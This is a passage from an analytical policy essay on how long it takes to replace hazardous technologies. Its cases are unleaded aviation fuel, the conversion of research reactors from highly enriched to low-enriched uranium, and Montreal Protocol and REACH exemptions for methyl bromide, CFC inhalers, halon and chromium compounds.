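Turnover probably matters most, because it determines how much qualification is needed. If cars last 12 years and sales are steady, a rule for new cars reaches 90% of the fleet in about 11 years. If aircraft last 40 years, the same rule takes 36. A rule for new aircraft made in 1975 would have reached 90% of the fleet by about 2011, but one made in 2027 would take until 2063. The FAA therefore needs a fuel that works in old engines, which the EPA never needed for cars. Slow turnover makes an early date for the rule more valuable, but aviation did not have one. The EPA did not formally find that lead from aircraft endangers health until 2023, and the FAA has not yet begun the rulemaking that this finding requires.

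The small market makes each of the other problems harder. Developers have to spread the cost of testing over far fewer gallons, and few airports can justify a second tank. Nationally, the higher price is a smaller obstacle. In July 2024, UL94 cost an average of 68 cents a gallon more than 100LL, or about 10%, at airports that sold both. At that premium, fuel for the entire fleet would cost about $120 million more a year.

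One pair of cases cannot show how much each difference contributed, because all five favoured faster replacement on the road. The cases are also imperfectly matched, since many aircraft engines need higher-octane fuel than cars do and engine failure is more dangerous in the air. Still, the comparison shows that neither the additive nor the country determines how long a replacement takes.

According to Swift Fuels, which makes UL94, more than 70% of American piston aircraft can use it with the right approval and so do not need 100-octane fuel. Yet in early 2025 only about one in 90 airports that sell aviation fuel offered it. The octane problem cannot explain the delay for these aircraft. More likely reasons are price, a shortage of tanks, the lack of any obligation to switch, and doubts about reliability. In October 2023 the University of North Dakota reported that exhaust valves were wearing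 into their seats in aircraft using UL94, the same kind of damage the EPA had feared in older cars.

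## Highly enriched uranium in research reactors

Engineers could calculate much of the performance shortfall of a safer research reactor fuel before anyone made it. By contrast, they often have to run an old engine to learn whether an unleaded fuel will damage it.

Research reactors produce neutrons rather than electricity. Scientists and companies use the neutrons to study materials, make medical isotopes and treat silicon for electronics. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few percent, while some research reactors use uranium enriched to 93%. Regulators class uranium as highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more and as low-enriched (LEU) below that.

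A bomb needs less uranium if the uranium is more highly enriched. The amount that can just sustain a chain reaction is three to four times as large at 45% enrichment as at 90%, and 12 to 15 times as large at 20%, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). Experts consider a weapon impractical below 20%. *The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021) adds that highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, which makes it fairly safe to handle and hard to detect. Many research reactors are at universities or other sites with lighter security than military sites.

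Using fuel enriched to far below 20% would create a different risk, because the reactor would produce more plutonium. A 40-megawatt reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for at least one bomb. The same reactor running on weapon-grade uranium would make less than 0.1 kg. Fuel just under 20% keeps both risks low, so the conversion programmes aim for 19.75%.

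In 1955 the United States began offering other countries fuel enriched to 20%. From 1958 it also exported highly enriched uranium, mainly because reactors performed better with it. India's nuclear test in 1974 drew attention to the danger of these exports, and in 1978 the American government began a programme to convert the reactors back to low-enriched uranium.

### Why the safer fuel has to be denser

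A reactor needs a minimum amount of uranium-235 to start, and more to run for a useful time before refuelling. The mass of LEU that replaces a given mass of HEU is therefore

M(LEU)/M(HEU) = (93/19.75) × penalty = 4.7 × penalty.

The penalty is between 1.2 and 2.0, depending on the reactor. Most of the added uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, and other elements in the new fuel may absorb more. Operators may also have to raise the reactor's power to give experiments as many neutrons as before, which uses up the fuel faster. With the penalty included, replacing 1 kg of HEU takes 5.6 to 9.4 kg of LEU.

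The designers of a new reactor could make the core bigger to hold the extra uranium. In an existing reactor, the extra uranium has to fit into the same space. The fuel sits in thin plates separated by narrow channels of cooling water, so thicker plates would leave less room for water. A larger core would displace the experiments around it.

In most of these plates, an aluminium shell encloses particles of a uranium compound mixed with aluminium powder. Manufacturers cannot reliably make plates in which the particles fill more than about half of the mixture. To fit more uranium into a plate, they need a compound that contains more uranium, or a solid sheet of metal with no aluminium mixed in.

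| Fuel | Uranium, grams per cubic centimetre | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Fuels of 1978, with HEU | 0.5 to 1.7 | In use when the programme began |
| Improved versions, with LEU | 2.3 to 3.7 | Qualified by 1989 |
| Uranium silicide | 4.8 | Available from the late 1980s |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles | 8 to 8.5 | First full-sized plates failed at high power in 2003 |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | Up to 15.9 | Not yet approved in 2026 |

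If a reactor's highly enriched fuel held 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, its low-enriched replacement would need about 9.5 grams even with the smallest penalty. Later studies found a similar figure, 9 grams, for most of the remaining American reactors. Silicide fuel provides about half of that.

### The easier reactors

Silicide fuel was dense enough for medium-power reactors, so LEU matched highly enriched fuel in them about ten years after the programme started, but the conversions were spread over more than twenty years after that. Japan's materials-testing reactor started using LEU silicide in 1994, the Dutch High Flux Reactor in 2006, South Africa's SAFARI in 2009 and Poland's MARIA in 2012. Even when a suitable fuel exists, a conversion takes time because the owner has to agree, analysts have to redo the safety case, a regulator has to review it and a factory has to make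 the fuel. The National Academies estimate that this generally takes less than nine years.

Research on silicide fuel, part of a programme to replace HEU, also made HEU more useful. Germany's FRM II reactor, which opened in 2004, combines the dense silicide with HEU to get a more intense source of neutrons from a small core. Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of spillover.

### Swollen plates and slow tests

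About a dozen high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe needed a fuel denser than silicide. By the end of the 1990s, engineers had turned to an alloy of uranium and molybdenum (U-Mo). In early tests, small plates survived in an Idaho reactor, and full-sized plates survived at low power in a French one.

In 2003, full-sized plates at higher power swelled like pillows in two tests, one in France and one in Belgium. A swollen plate can block its own cooling water, fail and contaminate the reactor. The alloy particles had reacted with the surrounding aluminium and left large voids. When engineers re-examined some of the small plates that had passed, they found an early stage of the same reaction, but those plates had been too small to swell.

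Adding silicon to the aluminium or coating the particles fixed much of the problem. The improved plates lasted for about 4.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, a measure of the energy the fuel has released, whereas the earlier plates had failed before reaching 2.5 × 10²¹. The fuel still had to reach 6.8 × 10²¹ to serve all four European reactors. The American programme chose solid foil instead because its reactors needed the higher density. Many of the first foil samples also failed because the aluminium shell peeled away, until engineers put a layer of zirconium between the foil and the shell.

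One round of testing consists of these steps:

| Step | Usual time, in months |
|---|---|
| Define the experiment | 3 to 6 |
| Design it and make the samples | 6 to 12 |
| Irradiate the samples in a reactor | 6 to 12, often more |
| Wait for their radioactivity to fall | 6 to 9 |
| Examine them | 6 to 9 for first results |
| Analyse the results | 3 to 6 |

Some of the early steps can overlap, so a round takes two to four years. Regulatory approval then adds one to three. If a fuel has to pass n rounds in sequence, the shortest possible development time is roughly

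T = n × (2 to 4 years) + (1 to 3 years).

T is 7 to 15 years if there are three rounds, one each for small plates, full-sized plates and a complete fuel assembly. Each failure that requires another round adds two to four years. Work on U-Mo began almost 30 years ago, so it has already taken nearly twice the upper estimate of 15 years.

Peter Hanlon, who was in charge of conversions at the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told Physics Today that more money would not speed up this work (*Reactor conversions need time, not more money*, 2016). He was right about a single round of testing, because more money can't make radioactive samples cool faster. But it can pay for testing several fuels at once, which saves years if the preferred fuel fails. Few reactors can run such tests, which limits this approach too.

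Better management would also have helped. The test cycle sets a minimum time for each attempt, but good planning can reduce the number of attempts. Alan Kuperman, who studies nuclear proliferation at the University of Texas, told Physics Today that the department had spent many years on fuels that manufacturers could not make. The National Academies similarly found that the programme had not involved manufacturers enough while developing the fuel. By the time it chose solid foil, it was too far behind to explore alternatives that would be easier to make.

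### No noticeable loss of performance

An international study in 1980 set the condition that conversion should cause no more than a "marginal" loss of performance or increase in operating cost. The American programme similarly requires the new fuel to last about as long as the old, meet the safety criteria and let the reactor continue its mission. Without these conditions, operators and the scientists who use the reactors would have had little reason to cooperate.

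Because of the promise, the programme had to develop a fuel that was close to a drop-in substitute. Unlike the FAA, which planned for changes to aircraft, the reactor programme kept the old core and waited for a fuel that would fit it. This made each conversion easier but made the fuel harder to develop.

Under a 1986 US regulation, civilian reactor operators must convert from highly enriched uranium (HEU) to low-enriched uranium (LEU) once an acceptable LEU fuel is available, unless the reactor has a unique purpose. A 1992 law limited HEU exports to users who could not yet use LEU and had promised to switch when they could. Neither set a deadline for reactors to convert or close. Reactor operators could keep buying HEU until the replacement was just as good, whereas the Montreal Protocol made CFCs scarcer before refrigerator makers had a replacement.

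Operators made some concessions. MIT agreed to remove the cooling fins from its fuel plates, which made the new fuel easier to manufacture. The University of Missouri and Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to make up for lost neutrons by running their reactors at higher power after conversion.

The new fuel may also be too expensive. In 2014, a manufacturer estimated that making the foil fuel would cost between 5% less and 81% more than making HEU fuel, depending on the reactor. The manufacturer assumed that the new process would waste no more material than the old one, which the National Academies considered too optimistic.

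### Conversions and closures

The American programme's totals count both reactors that switched fuel and reactors that closed. Readers can separate the two groups up to 2014 using annual figures in the National Academies report.

| Period | Converted | Shut down | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–2003 | About 40 | Not counted | About 40 |
| 2004–2008 | 18 | 6 | About 64 |
| 2009–2014 | 9 | 17 | About 90 |
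| 2015–2025 | 21 together | | 111 |

The last 21 include up to five plants that make medical isotopes. Conversions rose from about 1.5 a year before 2004 to 3.6 a year in 2004–2008, then fell back to 1.5. By 2009 most reactors that could use an existing fuel had switched.

Closures made up about two-thirds of the total in 2009–2014. Very few resulted from efforts to reduce HEU use. Most of the reactors closed because they were obsolete, expensive or no longer needed, in some cases because computer models had replaced them. Closing a reactor reduces the danger once its fuel is gone, but it is not substitution, so a takeover time estimated from the combined totals would overstate LEU's success.

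The programme counts a reactor as converted when its first assembly of low-enriched uranium goes in, so its conversion figures include reactors that have only begun to switch. The University of Michigan's reactor reached that point in 1981. It took three years to switch completely, and its used highly enriched uranium stayed on site until October 1987.

Counting reactors also gives small and large ones equal weight. Eight of the reactors that are hardest to convert, five American and three European, together used about 370 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to 2006 data. Two of them, in Idaho and at Oak Ridge, used more than half of it.

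The 111th facility was a research installation at Kyoto University. Two of its cores needed a new U-Mo fuel, which took a "decade-long effort" by Japan, the United States, France and South Korea, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). The installation stopped operating in 2021 and as of December 2025 did not yet have permission to restart. The conversion shows that factories can make a U-Mo fuel in quantity. But the Kyoto cores run at almost no power, so using the fuel there does not test whether it can withstand the conditions that made the plates swell in 2003.

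### The slipping completion date

The National Academies collected the completion dates that the Department of Energy had reported to Congress.

| Year of forecast | Expected completion | Years away | Reactors on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2013 | 9 | Not reported |
| 2005 | 2014 | 9 | 105 |
| 2007 | 2018 | 11 | 129 |
| 2010 | 2020 | 10 | 200 |
| 2012 | 2025 | 13 | 200 |
| 2013 | 2030 | 17 | 200 |
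| 2014 | 2035 | 21 | 200 |

In ten years, the expected completion date slipped by 22 years. The department kept adding reactors to the list, which explains some of the early delay. But between 2011 and 2014 the date moved from 2020 to 2035 while the list stayed at 200 reactors. By then the main technical causes of delay were failed tests and trouble making the foil.

The forecasts for the fuel itself slipped in a similar way. In 2009 the department expected to qualify the foil by 2011, but by 2015 it expected to do so in 2022. A schedule with little room for failed tests gives a date close to the earliest possible one, so successive forecasts tend to get later.

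The National Academies called the 2035 date highly uncertain, mainly for nontechnical reasons, especially Russia's lack of interest. Russia had more than 40% of the remaining civilian HEU reactors, and by 2021 it had more than half, Pomper and colleagues report. Studies had found that one Russian reactor, MIR.M1, could switch to a moderate-density U-Mo fuel without losing performance, but Russia had no plans to convert it.

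### The remaining reactors in 2026

None of the six American high-performance reactors has converted to low-enriched uranium. They are at MIT, the University of Missouri, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland, Oak Ridge and the Idaho National Laboratory, which has two. In 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration planned to convert them between 2026 and 2032.

In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) proposed to stop the programme and use money left from earlier years to finish the tests under way and record the data. Congress instead gave $143.2 million to the wider budget for reactor conversion and uranium supply, more than twice the $63.4 million requested. The department's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says it plans to spend the extra money for the six reactors through fiscal 2027.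 About ten years before the proposal to stop the programme, an independent review had named the long timeline as its biggest risk, because nobody could guarantee political support for so long.

NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* reports that the foil is in the final stage of demonstrations before an application for approval. According to Nuclear Engineering International, MIT's preliminary safety analysis shows that its reactor could run safely on the new fuel, but MIT must still submit a final analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors, scheduled two days of talks with NNSA in June 2026. The agenda in the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) covered how to qualify the fuel, the ability to manufacture it and the work needed to convert the three reactors. Even if testing had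 finished in June 2026, one to three years of review would put approval between 2027 and 2029.

gHale (2026) reports in *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* that Belgium's nuclear research centre has asked regulators to let it run its BR2 reactor on less enriched fuel. The French company Framatome has made the first trial fuel plates for the project to convert Germany's FRM II, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). The plates contain depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-235, so they test the manufacturing process rather than the fuel's behaviour in a reactor.

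### Accepting a weaker fuel

Some of these reactors might have converted decades ago if their users had accepted worse performance. The National Academies estimated the enrichment each reactor would need to perform as well as before with silicide fuel. Dividing that enrichment by 19.75% gives the performance gap of LEU silicide, measured by the shortfall of uranium-235 in each fuel assembly.

| Reactor | Enrichment needed with silicide | Performance gap |
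|---|---|---|
| NIST | About 25% | 1.3 |
| BR2 (Belgium), RHF (France) | About 27% | 1.4 |
| MIT | About 35% | 1.8 |
| Idaho, Oak Ridge | 35–40% | 1.8–2.0 |
| Missouri | About 45% | 2.3 |
| FRM II (Germany) | 50–60% | 2.5–3.0 |

With a gap of 1.3 or 1.4, a reactor might have kept running with more frequent refuelling and less time for experiments. Since silicide became available in the late 1980s and conversions usually take less than nine years, the NIST, Belgian and French reactors could perhaps have switched by the late 1990s. With a gap of 2 or more, a reactor might not start without a larger core. These figures are rough, and each reactor would have needed its own safety analysis, but they suggest that the requirement of equal performance accounts for most of the delay at the first three reactors and much less at Missouri or FRM II.

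An intermediate enrichment would have avoided the loss of performance. In 2016 the National Academies recommended silicide fuel at the lowest practical enrichment, 45% or less for most of the reactors. They estimated that most could switch within five years, which would avoid shipping more than 3 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium over about 17 years. Their rough measure of risk divides the extra fuel a reactor would use by the extra uranium a bomb would need:

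45% fuel: 2.0/3.4 = 0.59, and 20% fuel: 4.4/13.6 = 0.32.

Weapon-grade fuel scores 1, so the intermediate step would bring about 60% of the benefit of full conversion.

Kuperman objected that operators would be reluctant to change fuels twice and that someone might design new reactors for the 45% fuel. William Tobey, who had run the conversion programme and sat on the National Academies committee, argued in the Belfer Center's *Fresh Thinking on Highly Enriched Uranium Research Reactor Conversions* that the lower risk in the meantime would outweigh a delay in the final conversion. Experience with Soviet-supplied reactors partly supports Tobey. The Soviet Union began moving its foreign customers from 80% to 36% fuel in the 1980s, and Russia later helped convert all of those outside the former Soviet Union to LEU. However, most of these reactors were easier to convert, and the United States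 assisted with the final step.

The delay since 2016 also strengthens Tobey's case. If the American reactors had switched to the intermediate fuel by 2021, then at their earlier rates of use they would have used over a tonne less weapon-grade uranium by the end of 2026. The American programme had considered an intermediate step of 45% enrichment from the start but dropped it in the late 1980s, when silicide fuel made full conversion seem close.

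Building new reactors would have removed the problem of fitting more uranium into an old core. South Korea, for example, designed its Kijang reactor around LEU. Under the 2015 schedule, the American reactors will be 65 years old on average when they convert, so they date from about 1965. If the government had decided in 1978 to replace each one at 50 with a reactor designed for LEU, the average replacement would have come in about 2015. This would probably have cost far more than developing a fuel, but it would also have provided new laboratories.

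In 2016 the United States still had no national plan for replacing its research reactors. The Department of Energy now intends to work with Missouri and NIST to make new reactor designs harder to misuse. Building new reactors ends the use of HEU only if governments require them to run without it, and Russia started up a new HEU-fuelled reactor shortly before Pomper and colleagues wrote in 2021.

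## Exemptions, extensions and bad substitutes

The American reactor rule let operators keep highly enriched uranium until an equally good fuel existed. Many other bans take effect on a fixed date, and users who still have no substitute must ask for an exemption. Regulators' files on these requests show how long the restricted technology stays in use after that date, though most of the information in them comes from people who want more time.

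### How an exemption works

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases. It also destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol ended its production for most uses in industrialised countries at the start of 2005. Growers who still needed it could apply to their government for a "critical use" exemption. The government chose which requests to nominate, the treaty's expert panel (TEAP) reviewed them, and the treaty's members decided how many tonnes to allow. In the United States, each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

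TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the full test. The country must find that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption". It must also find that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local conditions. Existing stocks must be too small to meet the need, users must have cut their use and emissions as far as feasible, and the country must be working on alternatives. TEAP checks every condition except market disruption, which the applicant's government judges.

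Inhalers that used CFCs went through a similar process. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has its own.

| Exemption | Who applies | Who reviews | Who decides | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide | Growers, through their government | TEAP | Treaty members | 1 year |
| CFC inhalers | Manufacturers, through their government | TEAP | Treaty members | 1 year |
| REACH | The company that uses or supplies the substance | Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency | European Commission | 4, 7 or 12 years |

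### Methyl bromide after 2005

These are the amounts that the treaty's members allowed industrialised countries for critical uses.

| Year | All industrialised countries, tonnes | United States, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 |
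| 2013 | 611 | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2015 | 412 | 377 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 |
| 2017–2023 | 34–35 a year | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 |

Methyl bromide use took 21 years to end, but the amount fell by 92% in the first seven. The nine years from 2017 to 2025 account for only 0.4% of the methyl bromide these exemptions allowed.

In 2006 the largest American exemptions were for tomatoes (2,476 tonnes), strawberries (1,731) and peppers (1,244). Pepper growers had no exemption by 2012, and tomato growers had none by 2013. Strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured ham, who fumigated their smokehouses, kept theirs until 2016. After that, the only exemptions were for Australian and Canadian nurseries that raise young strawberry plants.

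Growers turned to other fumigants, steam, grafted plants and growing without soil, often in combination, and no single substitute ended the exemptions. TEAP recommended smaller amounts where it judged that an alternative would work, and the treaty's members required each country to file a plan for ending its critical uses.

The last holdout was a nursery business on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The provincial government did not accept the main alternative fumigants because they might contaminate groundwater. That left growing plants in an artificial medium, which was expensive on a large scale. *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol records Canada's promise not to apply for an exemption for 2026. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated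 end-use products?* (2025).

Developing countries had until 2015 to replace the uses that the treaty controlled. By then they had replaced 91.5% of them, partly with money from the Multilateral Fund. Their exemptions never exceeded 400 tonnes a year and ended after 2023. This fits Grubler and colleagues' finding that late adopters switch faster.

The treaty has never limited methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment use, the treatment of goods to keep them from carrying pests across borders. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), more than the critical-use exemptions allowed in any year after 2007. Nobody has to apply for this exemption or show that no alternative exists. The United States also counts soil treatment for some nursery crops as quarantine use,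 and TEAP (2026) notes that no other country does so.

Controlling some quarantine pests may require methyl bromide for a long time. But pre-shipment treatments make up about 35% of exempt use, and TEAP (2025) found that most of them have alternatives.

New Zealand cut its quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. A stricter limit on workers' exposure had encouraged companies to capture the gas after fumigation, which doubled the cost of using it and made stripping the bark from logs competitive. Some of the reduction came from moving fumigation to India, which agreed to treat some logs on arrival.

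### Inhalers

Industrialised countries ended most CFC production in 1996 but kept an exemption for metered-dose inhalers, in which a propellant pushes a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. In 1998 the world used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs to make some 500 million of these inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). An industry article, *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, dates the peak in CFC use for inhalers to 1997, the year after the general ban. By 2013 use had fallen to about 300 tonnes, and manufacturers expected 2015 to be the last year of exemptions.

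In the United States, the medicines regulator FDA decided which inhalers were still essential, and EPA then applied to the treaty's members each year for an exemption. In October 2013, FDA was about to remove the last CFC inhalers from the market (Gaffney, *FDA Prepares to Remove Last of CFC-Containing Products from Market*, 2013). The legal exemption expired in February 2017, according to the American Thoracic Society's *EPA Ends Medical Use Exemption for CFCs in Respiratory Drugs* (2016). The last use therefore came 18 to 21 years after the general ban, depending on which date one counts.

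Much of the delay came from qualifying the substitutes. A new propellant changes how the medicine mixes and sprays, so regulators had to approve each reformulated product. In 1998, about 17 years before the exemptions were expected to end, the European Commission wrote that alternatives were becoming available throughout the European Community.

American patients paid more after the switch. The new inhalers were under patent, while some of the old ones had cheap generic versions. The higher price came more from a lack of competition than from the cost of the new propellant, so it could last until the patents expired or rival products arrived.

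An exemption allows companies to make the restricted technology but does not require them to. TEAP's *Final Report on Decision XX/4* (2009) warned that the supply of CFCs pure enough for medicine was uncertain after 2009. It advised countries to finish the switch to CFC-free inhalers as quickly as possible, because patients could otherwise lose the old inhalers before they had new ones.

### Halon in aircraft

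Halon 1301 is a gas that puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. Weight for weight, it destroys at least ten times as much ozone as the most common CFCs. Industrialised countries stopped producing halons in 1994, but the Montreal Protocol does not restrict their use. Airlines have relied on recycled halon ever since, without needing a production exemption.

After more than 30 years of research, no substitute for halon is in service in aircraft engines or cargo holds. Hand-held extinguishers were easier to replace because they are not built into the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, prohibited halon ones on aircraft built from 2018 onward.

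ICAO also set a 2024 cut-off for cargo holds, but only in completely new aircraft designs. In 2025 its assembly asked its council to propose a revised date. TEAP says the 2024 cut-off was removed, although the resolution still contains a clause requiring a date "in the 2024 timeframe".

The supply of recycled halon is now a more pressing limit. TEAP's estimates of when it will run out have moved closer.

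| Year of estimate | Available halon 1301, tonnes | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 4,200–8,600 | 2031–2039 |

Developing an aircraft takes over ten years, manufacturing can continue for another 20, and each aircraft flies for 20 to 30 years. An aircraft designed today to use halon could therefore need it into the 2080s. Industry representatives have told TEAP that they intend to seek an exemption for new halon production. If they succeed, halon production for aircraft could restart about 40 years after it stopped.

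### The European files

Under REACH, a company needs permission for each use of a listed substance after its ban takes effect. Permission lasts for a set review period, and a company that needs longer must file a report justifying the use again.

Doyle (2025) reported in *Authorisation and Restrictions* that, by the European Chemicals Agency's count, companies had sought permission for 585 uses, including requests to continue. Compounds of chromium(VI), a carcinogen used in metal plating, accounted for 55% of them.

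| Applications received | Listed substances |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| First applications only | 20 |
| First applications and requests to continue | 12 |

Nobody applied to use almost half of the listed substances. Some of these had good substitutes, but others may have had few European users to begin with, or users who moved production abroad. Companies applied to use the other 32 substances and later asked to continue using 12 of them, so for at least three in eight, one or more companies did not expect to finish switching in time. This proportion could rise, because many review periods have not ended. Because it counts substances, it can't be used to estimate how many companies switched on time.

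Some of the exempted uses are hardly essential. In February 2026, more than eight years after the ban on chromium trioxide took effect, the European Commission's *Decision partially granting an authorisation* (2026) allowed a Romanian company to use it to plate plastic parts for coffee machines and bathrooms. On the same day, the Commission's *Decision granting an authorisation* (2026) allowed a Portuguese company to use it on car parts. A decorative finish can pass the law's test of benefits against risks if a factory's jobs depend on it.

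### How applicants bias the record

A company that has already switched has no reason to apply for an exemption, so exemption files overrepresent the hardest cases. Applicants also know more about their own processes than the regulator does, and they gain if the regulator believes that switching is difficult. Applicants for methyl bromide lose little by asking for too much, but may lose a crop if they ask for too little.

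For 2005, the first year of methyl bromide exemptions, industrialised countries requested 18,700 tonnes and received 16,050, but users reported using only about 11,500. Requests were about 60% higher than reported use. Some of the difference may be due to old stocks, which American companies reduced by about 3,000 tonnes that year, rather than to exaggerated requests.

Sellers of a substitute have the opposite incentive, as the dispute over unleaded aviation fuel shows. A regulator that hears from both sides learns more, but many substitutes have no established seller to argue for them. For example, no company profits much when a grower covers the soil with a better plastic film and uses less fumigant gas.

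The time estimates in these files are best read as upper limits for ordinary users, but they can be too short for the hardest uses, as with halon.

### Do exemptions prolong the hazard?

The best argument against exemptions is that they remove the reason to develop a substitute. Few buyers will pay for a better product while the old one is legal and cheap, so the claim that there is "no feasible alternative" remains true partly because regulators keep accepting it. Down To Earth (2004) complained that rich countries had obtained extensions for methyl bromide by arguing that they had no economically viable substitute.

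American companies held about 13,000 tonnes of methyl bromide at the end of 2004, more than the entire US exemption for 2005. Much of it was privately owned and may not have been available to critical users, but the exemption allowed new production despite these stocks. Halon also supports the argument, because TEAP reports that dropping the 2024 date for cargo holds has "removed some of the pressure" to have a substitute soon.

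The best argument for exemptions is that without them, a ban has to wait until the hardest use has a substitute. When governments brought the CFC deadline forward in 1992, they also adopted the rules for exempting essential uses. In 1997, they adopted the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide and the test for critical-use exemptions at the same meeting. The exemptions gave countries with users who could not yet switch much less reason to block either deadline.

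Delaying the whole CFC ban until CFC-free inhalers were ready would have done far more damage than exempting inhalers. According to a 1972 DuPont letter quoted by Andersen and colleagues, the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons a year, or about 450,000 tonnes, mostly CFCs. Twenty years of inhaler production at the peak rate would have used 200,000 tonnes, less than half of that annual total.

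Methyl bromide supports both arguments, because the same chemical had two kinds of exemption. Critical users had to reapply regularly for a fixed number of tonnes, and their exemptions fell by 92% in seven years. Quarantine and pre-shipment users had no limit and did not have to apply, and they still use about 8,000 tonnes a year. The comparison is imperfect, since quarantine treatments have to kill almost every pest and some importing countries insist on methyl bromide. But many pre-shipment users have an alternative and have not switched, which suggests that exemptions do the most harm when users never have to justify them again.

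### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

Even when users give up the incumbent on time, the substitute may cause a new problem. Ozone-depleting refrigerants are the best-documented case.

| Chemicals | Main problem | First treaty limit agreed | End date, industrialised countries | End date, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Destroy ozone and warm the climate | 1987 | 1996 | 2010 |
| HCFCs | Destroy less ozone but also warm the climate | 1992 | 2020, with small amounts for servicing until 2030 | 2030, with small amounts for servicing until 2040 |
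| HFCs | Warm the climate | 2016 | None; 85% cut by 2036 | None; 80–85% cut by 2045–2047 |

The HFC limits come from the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The EU has gone further and plans to end its supply of HFCs by 2050. Refrigeration companies are now adopting a fourth group, the HFOs, which warm the climate very little. But many HFOs count as PFAS, the persistent chemicals found in firefighting foam, and some break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which is also a PFAS under broad definitions.

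When a rule restricts one named substance, the cheapest response is usually to switch to a chemically similar one, which manufacturers already know how to make and which is more likely to work in existing equipment. But the property that makes a chemical useful may also make it harmful. CFCs were safe to handle because they hardly reacted with anything, and for the same reason they survived long enough to reach the ozone layer. A substitute that keeps the useful property may keep the harm too, and regulators must usually prove that harm for each new substance.

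The harm from a substitute can sometimes be foreseen. Andersen and colleagues report that the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments therefore had good reason to suspect that related chemicals such as HFCs were too, long before the treaty limited HFCs in 2016.

### Restricting a whole group

One way to avoid bad substitutes is to restrict a whole chemical family at once. The EU is considering this for PFAS, using a broad definition based on chemical structure. TEAP objects that the definition covers some substances far less harmful than the PFAS that prompted the proposal.

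2-BTP is the substitute for halon in hand-held aircraft extinguishers. The leading candidate for cargo holds is a half-and-half mixture of 2-BTP and carbon dioxide, which no aircraft manufacturer or aviation authority has yet approved. In March 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency proposed a 12-year exemption for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers, but not for the cargo mixture. Aircraft makers now doubt that the mixture has a future and intend to keep using halon in their next designs. Fear of a regrettable substitution is therefore prolonging the use of halon, which nearly everyone agrees is worse than the substitute.

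Inhaler companies have a similar problem. The two HFCs that replaced CFCs in inhalers warm the climate 1,430 and 3,220 times as much as carbon dioxide, according to a European Union submission to the treaty. One of the two new propellants warms it 124 times as much. The other warms it about as much as carbon dioxide does, but it is a PFAS under a widely used definition. At least ten companies are developing inhalers that use one or both of the new propellants, and the first is on sale in Britain.

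Restricting similar hazards as a group is still sensible, but it makes exemptions more important. Maine, for example, has banned products containing PFAS, but the ban does not apply until 2040 to refrigerants, inhalers and other uses covered by the Montreal Protocol.

### When an imperfect substitute is worth having

An interim substitute reduces harm now but may delay something better, because users who have just bought new equipment do not want to replace it again. Suppose the incumbent does harm H each year and the interim substitute does harm h. A harmless substitute would arrive in T years if users waited for it, or in T + d years if they adopted the interim one. Waiting causes total harm H × T, and switching now causes h × (T + d). Switching now is better if

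d/T < H/h − 1.

If the interim substitute does a tenth as much harm as the restricted technology and the harmless substitute is ten years away, switching now is better unless it delays the harmless one by more than 90 years. If the interim substitute does 80% as much harm, waiting is better if the delay would be more than two and a half years.

By this test most HCFCs were worth adopting, since the most common one destroys about a twentieth as much ozone as the main CFCs. HFC-134a also passes on climate grounds, because it warms the climate less than a seventh as much as CFC-12, which it replaced. But the answer changes if a better substitute is already available. German refrigerator makers had largely switched to hydrocarbons by 1996, so for household refrigerators T was close to zero, and adopting HFC-134a mainly added a second transition.

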